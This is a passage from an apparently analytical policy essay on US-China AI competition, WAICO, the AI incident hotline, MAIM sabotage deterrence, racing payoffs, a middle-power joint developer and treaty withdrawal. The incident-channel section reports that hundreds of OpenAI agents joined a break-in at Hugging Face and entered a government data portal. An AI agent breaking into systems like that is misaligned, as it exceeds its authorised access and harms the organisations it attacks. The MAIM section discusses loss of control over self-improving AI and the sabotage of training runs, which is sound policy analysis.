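Publishing models could do the most damage to a regime's influence over third countries. In *China's AI Strategy*, the scholar Di Dongsheng argues that China should use subsidies, loans and diplomatic pressure to get as many countries as possible to adopt Chinese AI. He compares this to Mao's strategy of winning the countryside before surrounding the cities. In this comparison, the United States is the city and everyone who wants cheap, open models is the countryside. A government that can download a model a few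 months behind the frontier has less reason to accept a restricted one on the members' terms.

China can also retaliate with minerals, and in 2025 it got a US export control loosened this way. On 9 October it announced new export controls on rare earths, metals that carmakers and weapons manufacturers need for magnets. Three weeks later Trump and Xi made a deal. According to The Telegraph India's *Trump and Xi announce pause on rare earth controls*, China paused the new controls for a year, and in exchange the United States suspended a rule that had made it harder for blacklisted Chinese companies to buy technology through affiliates.

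The threat has been less effective since. When the Commerce Department restricted rented chips in November 2026, China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, as The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports. Beijing had also suspended a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, and that suspension was due to expire later that month. But using this leverage also hurts China. An economist at the bank Natixis told the newspaper that new rare-earth controls would end the trade truce, which lasts until 10 January 2027. They would also give importers another reason to find new suppliers.

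### China's stated position

The Chinese government criticized Amodei's September essay, in which he said a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the world and called for keeping the chip controls. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun accused him of fearmongering that would disrupt global governance of AI. The state-run Global Times called the essay a Cold War playbook. The commerce ministry had already responded to the distillation charges by accusing the United States of seeking to monopolize the AI industry.

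Amodei also wrote that slowing AI worldwide would require China's cooperation. Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told KPBS that the obvious question in Beijing is what cooperation on safety would look like while the United States restricts China's access to chips. The question is reasonable, because if both countries froze their models today, China would stay about seven months behind and have far fewer chips when the freeze ended.

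Chinese officials do seem to worry about AI itself. The day after Amodei's essay appeared, Chen Yixin, the head of China's Ministry of State Security, published his own. He warned that "certain nations and organizations" could now find software flaws on a large scale and threaten China's critical infrastructure. American officials say much the same about Chinese models.

China's alternative is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Xi launched in Shanghai in July. He presented it as an answer to calls from the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, said at the launch that "a handful of countries or a handful of companies" can't govern AI. Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement, including Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Kazakhstan.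 Xinhua reports that by November WAICO had 38 founding members, about a fifth of the UN's total, and China had become the first to ratify.

No member of the G7 or the European Union signed at WAICO's launch, as The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* notes. UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization* reports that China's ambassador in Washington has invited the United States to join. It also describes WAICO as a competitor to Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure AI and chip supply chains.

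WAICO's published aims for safe and fair AI are broad and don't limit who may train a model. Its main attraction is probably practical help for countries that expect little from Washington. Iran joined in August. According to the Tehran Times article *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*, an Iranian foreign ministry official used WAICO's first summit to call for affordable access to computing power and models for every country, and complained that restrictions widen the gap between countries. He also blamed American and Israeli use of AI for the deaths of 168 students in a strike on an Iranian school. A government that sees frontier AI as a weapon against it won't be satisfied with cheaper access to it.

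### If China is inside

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, and their officials talked in between. AI came up each time:

| Meeting | Outcome on AI |
|---|---|
| Beijing, May | The leaders discussed an official AI dialogue but didn't formalise it |
| New York, 20 September | Scott Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng agreed to hold more talks |
| Washington, late September | The leaders agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a dialogue in November |
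| Shenzhen, 19 November | The leaders agreed that humans should be involved in major military decisions |

Lim and Kok report that after meeting He, Bessent said the United States had proposed the incident channel, through which each country would notify the other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Bessent didn't explain how it would work. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the Washington summit then ended without a formal AI agreement. The Los Angeles Times' *A grand display for Xi reveals the limits of Trump's summitry* (2026) reports that Trump ignored calls from industry and both American parties to negotiate a meaningful framework. The two governments announced the channel and the November dialogue on 26 September, as Xi returned to Beijing.

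Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", because China wanted to stop American progress. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes him as saying that the United States leads by at least a year, perhaps a year and a half, and that a leader shouldn't open up its work to a rival. Earlier that month he had called the push for a slowdown a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China get ahead.

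Epoch AI's estimate of a seven-month average lag suggests that Trump overestimates the lead. But if he is right, his argument against a short slowdown is weaker, because a country 12 to 18 months ahead could take several six-week delays like Anthropic's before anyone caught up. His objection to sharing research makes more sense, since sharing would give away some of the lead.

The agreement on military decisions is the most concrete result so far. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying that neither country should launch a major military operation without a human being involved. He also said this had nothing to do with competition, and that American companies needed to keep their lead. The two powers could therefore fully honour the agreement and still race to build better models.

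The incident channel could be useful after an accident. About 700 OpenAI agents took part in the Hugging Face break-in, and OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents also got into an Australian government data portal. If agents like these broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing might assume Washington had ordered it. But the September announcement didn't define an incident or specify who would answer the call. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor asking whether a stolen model or a market crash would count.

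Earlier hotlines have also failed when they were needed. In 1999, American officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes bombed China's embassy in Belgrade. In August 2022, Beijing suspended a hotline because Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, had visited Taiwan. The countries agreed to restore it in November 2023 but have used it little, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. Because China can suspend a hotline in protest, it will be least reliable during a crisis, when it is most needed.

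A real two-power regime would need a bigger trade. China would have to stop its companies from publishing their strongest models, and would lose influence in the countries it is courting. It would presumably want better chips than the H200 in return. Both governments fear hackers and terrorists with powerful models, so they might start by comparing how they test models before release, a step Bessent has said he expects. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that confidence in the American lead gives Trump room to talk, but that a grand bargain is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

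### Sabotage as a deterrent

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect the great powers to restrain one another without a grand bargain. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

Suppose China learns that an American company is about to let its models improve themselves without human help. If the project succeeds, the United States might get weapons and defences that make China's nuclear forces useless. If it fails badly, the company might lose control of a system that endangers China as well. Either outcome would hurt China, so it has a reason to stop the project. It could begin by spying and secretly corrupting training runs, then move on to cyberattacks on the data centres or their power supply, and finally bomb the data centres. The Americans know this and hold back, and the same threat restrains China.

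This is a serious problem for a regime whose members keep advancing, because the longer they stay ahead, the more an excluded power has to fear from waiting. Even if the members mean well, the outsider can't be sure of that and would have no remedy if it misjudged them. Admitting China doesn't remove the problem, since each member could still fear a breakthrough by another.

Deterrence works only if a rival can see the activity it is trying to deter. Even METR needed 11 weeks of inside access to judge how fast Anthropic's research was going. A foreign spy agency might know less than METR did, so the rival could strike too late or attack a harmless project because of a rumour. There is also no obvious red line to enforce, because AI takes over research gradually.

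Sabotage may not achieve much either. A developer can keep copies of its weights in several places and move its work to another data centre. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, and Iraq responded by expanding its weapons programme in secret. An attack on American data centres would also be an attack on a nuclear power, so Washington might not believe a Chinese threat to attack them until China was desperate enough to do it.

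Hendrycks and colleagues anticipate some of this, and want governments to tell each other in advance what would provoke an attack, build data centres away from cities, and let rivals see more of what happens inside them. These steps would probably help, but letting rivals see inside would conflict with the secrecy a restricted regime needs to keep its models from spreading.

### Does racing defeat itself?

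*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) starts from a similar fear but reaches a different conclusion, that the assumption motivating a race to superintelligence also makes the race extremely dangerous. A government that races normally believes superintelligence would give the winner a decisive military advantage. If that is true, rivals have a strong reason to attack before they lose. Developers in a hurry are also more likely to lose control of what they build. If the winner does keep control, the few people in charge could use the same power against their own democracy.

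They describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each side would prefer to hold back as long as the other does too. Some made-up payoffs show how this works, with higher numbers being better:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 3 each | US 0, China 2 |
| US races | US 2, China 0 | 1 each |

If China holds back, the United States gets a payoff of 3 by holding back and 2 by racing. If China races, the United States gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. With these payoffs, the United States should hold back whenever it thinks China is more than 50% likely to do the same. Inspections could make a big difference by giving each side a reason to believe the other will hold back.

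Suppose that winning a race against a rival that holds back is worth 4 instead of 2. The United States and China would then each do better by racing, whatever the other did, but each would get 1 instead of the 3 they would get if both held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Trust alone can't solve it, so the two governments would need a way to punish cheating.

Much of the disagreement is over whether that number is nearer 2 or 4. People who expect superintelligence to be easy to control, and who trust their own government with it, will choose a high number. Trump talks as if winning were worth a great deal. Katzke and Futerman can reply that he is ignoring the dangers of victory, but a government that misjudges the payoffs will still act on its own judgement. Their argument is also weaker if superintelligence wouldn't give anyone a decisive advantage, because rivals would then have less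 reason to attack, though they would also gain less by building it first.

Even two governments that agreed with Katzke and Futerman would struggle to check each other's small research projects. They would also have to persuade third countries to hold back.

### A developer for the middle powers

Twenty-nine researchers and policy experts, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, think the middle powers should build frontier AI themselves. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), published by an Oxford research group, argues that if other countries rely on American or Chinese models, the provider can raise prices, take their data or cut them off, but if they avoid those models, their economies and armies fall behind. Seven months after the blueprint appeared, the June order cut foreign users off from Anthropic's best models overnight.

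The blueprint proposes a joint developer with a few central sites. Members would contribute money, computing power or data. They would get guaranteed, cheap access to the models, and their companies would use the models to build products. The blueprint cites CERN, the European physics laboratory, and Airbus as examples of countries successfully sharing a large technical project.

It also projects what the most expensive projects in the industry will cost:

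| Year | Largest training run | Largest computing cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $0.5 billion | $3 billion |
| 2026 | $1.1 billion | $5.7 billion |
| 2027 | $2.8 billion | $10.8 billion |
| 2028 | $6.6 billion | $20.6 billion |

A group of rich countries could afford any of these. The EU alone has committed more than €20 billion to AI computing, including five "gigafactories", each supposed to have over 100,000 chips by 2027. But besides the final training run, a developer has to pay for many experiments and failed runs. Anthropic spent about $6 billion on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026, over five times the projected cost of that year's largest run. At that rate the EU's money would last less than two years. Abecassis and colleagues say that keeping up with the frontier would probably take significantly more investment, and that their projections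 are unreliable.

Computing power is an even bigger obstacle. The blueprint counts the equivalent of 79,000 H100s in the G7 countries other than the United States in October 2025, compared with 1.08 million in the United States. Both counts must be far too low, because Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone had 1.74 million two months later. The gigafactories would add at least 500,000 chips. Even if each were worth two H100s, the gigafactories would give the whole partnership less computing power than Anthropic had at the end of 2025.

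The blueprint replies that DeepSeek and the French company Mistral got fairly close to the frontier with much less money, and that the partnership could bet on new methods instead of matching the leaders' scale. It also expects the partnership to attract researchers. Of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers, 87 either come from or work in a country other than the United States and China. That count is generous, since it would include someone who left Canada for California 20 years ago and has no plans to return.

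A partnership like this could probably build a good model, perhaps about as good as the best Chinese ones. I doubt that it could keep up with Anthropic or OpenAI on the budgets Europe has discussed. It would also need American chips, as the blueprint acknowledges in a note, so the United States could stop it at the start. But the United States needs Dutch lithography machines and Korean memory, so refusing chips to its own suppliers would be a large risk.

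### What might buy their consent?

A partnership among excluded states could be useful to them even if it never reached the frontier. A credible threat to build their own developer would let them demand more from the states inside a restricted regime. Those states could offer them access to models, a share of the profits, votes or protection.

Access is the easiest thing to offer other states, but since June it has also been the hardest offer to believe. A written guarantee wouldn't have helped a European company that night, because the servers were under American control. MacAskill's plan to put half the data centres abroad and divide the encrypted weights among the founders would make a promise of access more credible. But Trump seems to want to keep data centres at home. According to TVN24's *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI*, he said after the Shenzhen summit that he would forbid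 American companies to build them outside the United States, though he admitted he hadn't yet discussed this with his advisers.

A share of the profits might not amount to much. MacAskill would give all countries in good standing a combined 10% of his proposed project. If the project were worth $2 trillion, that would be $200 billion, or about $24 for each person in the world. India wouldn't give up frontier AI for that. The offer becomes attractive only if the project ends up worth far more, and a country that expects that has more reason to want its own.

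A vote is worth more than access or a share because it lets a country object before the members do something it dislikes. But the members will mostly give votes to states they can't do without. The Netherlands and South Korea can bargain for a vote because the chip supply depends on them. Brazil and Nigeria have much less leverage and would probably have to settle for access and a small share. This may be why WAICO appeals to countries like Pakistan and Laos, which would not be founders under any Western design.

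Security guarantees helped persuade American allies to live without nuclear weapons, and they might work again with the same countries. The members could promise to protect them against AI-enabled attacks and give their defenders the best models early. This would be much harder to offer India, which has no defence treaty with the United States, and nearly impossible to offer Iran.

Even a fair bargain could become less acceptable over time. A country might agree to stay seven months behind while models are mainly useful for programming, but refuse once the models design weapons or run much of the economy. The members would have to improve their offer as they advanced.

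### How states leave

A state that joins an agreement and later changes its mind can usually leave. Finke reviewed earlier agreements on weapons and the environment and found that most let a member withdraw after giving notice. Under arms-control treaties, the member often has to explain which "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests, but it decides for itself whether they have.

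The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 looks most like a restricted AI regime, because it gave its members unequal rights. It allowed Japan three tons of large warships for every five allowed to the United States and Britain. Japan resented this and asked for equality. In 1934 it gave notice that it would withdraw, the treaty expired two years later, and the naval race resumed.

North Korea announced in 1993 that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, changed its mind before the notice took effect, and left in 2003. Many governments still don't accept that withdrawal as valid, but this didn't stop North Korea from testing a bomb. Strong states also leave treaties. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 because it wanted missile defences that the treaty banned, and it has twice given notice to leave the Paris climate agreement. An AI regime built around American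 chips and companies could hardly survive if the United States left.

Finke studies an agreement that limits training compute for NATO countries and China. He expects that if the great powers have no technical means to shut down one another's data centres, they would comply mainly to protect their reputations. Reputation matters more when a country wants to keep trading with the others, and he thinks it is uncertain how much states with advanced AI would still need that trade. A stronger option he mentions is for the members to jointly hold digital keys to each other's AI infrastructure. Any member could stop a cheater by withholding its key, but could also use the key for blackmail.

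He recommends a five-year term, during which a new organisation would work out when it was safe to loosen the limits. If members couldn't agree on its conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. A fixed term is easy to verify, but it gives developers a date to prepare for. A company that expected the limits to end in 2031 might spend 2030 buying chips.

The four months' notice that Finke would require for withdrawal is shorter than the notice required by about 72% of the 86 international agreements in a study he cites. It may still be too long for a regime whose members keep advancing. At METR's rate of doubling every 3.6 months, the length of the tasks that the best models can complete would slightly more than double before a departing state was free to act, so the state would want to start preparing in secret before it gave notice. Finke would leave out the right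 to withdraw if no country outside the agreement had a realistic chance of building frontier AI, but few governments would sign something so important without a way out.
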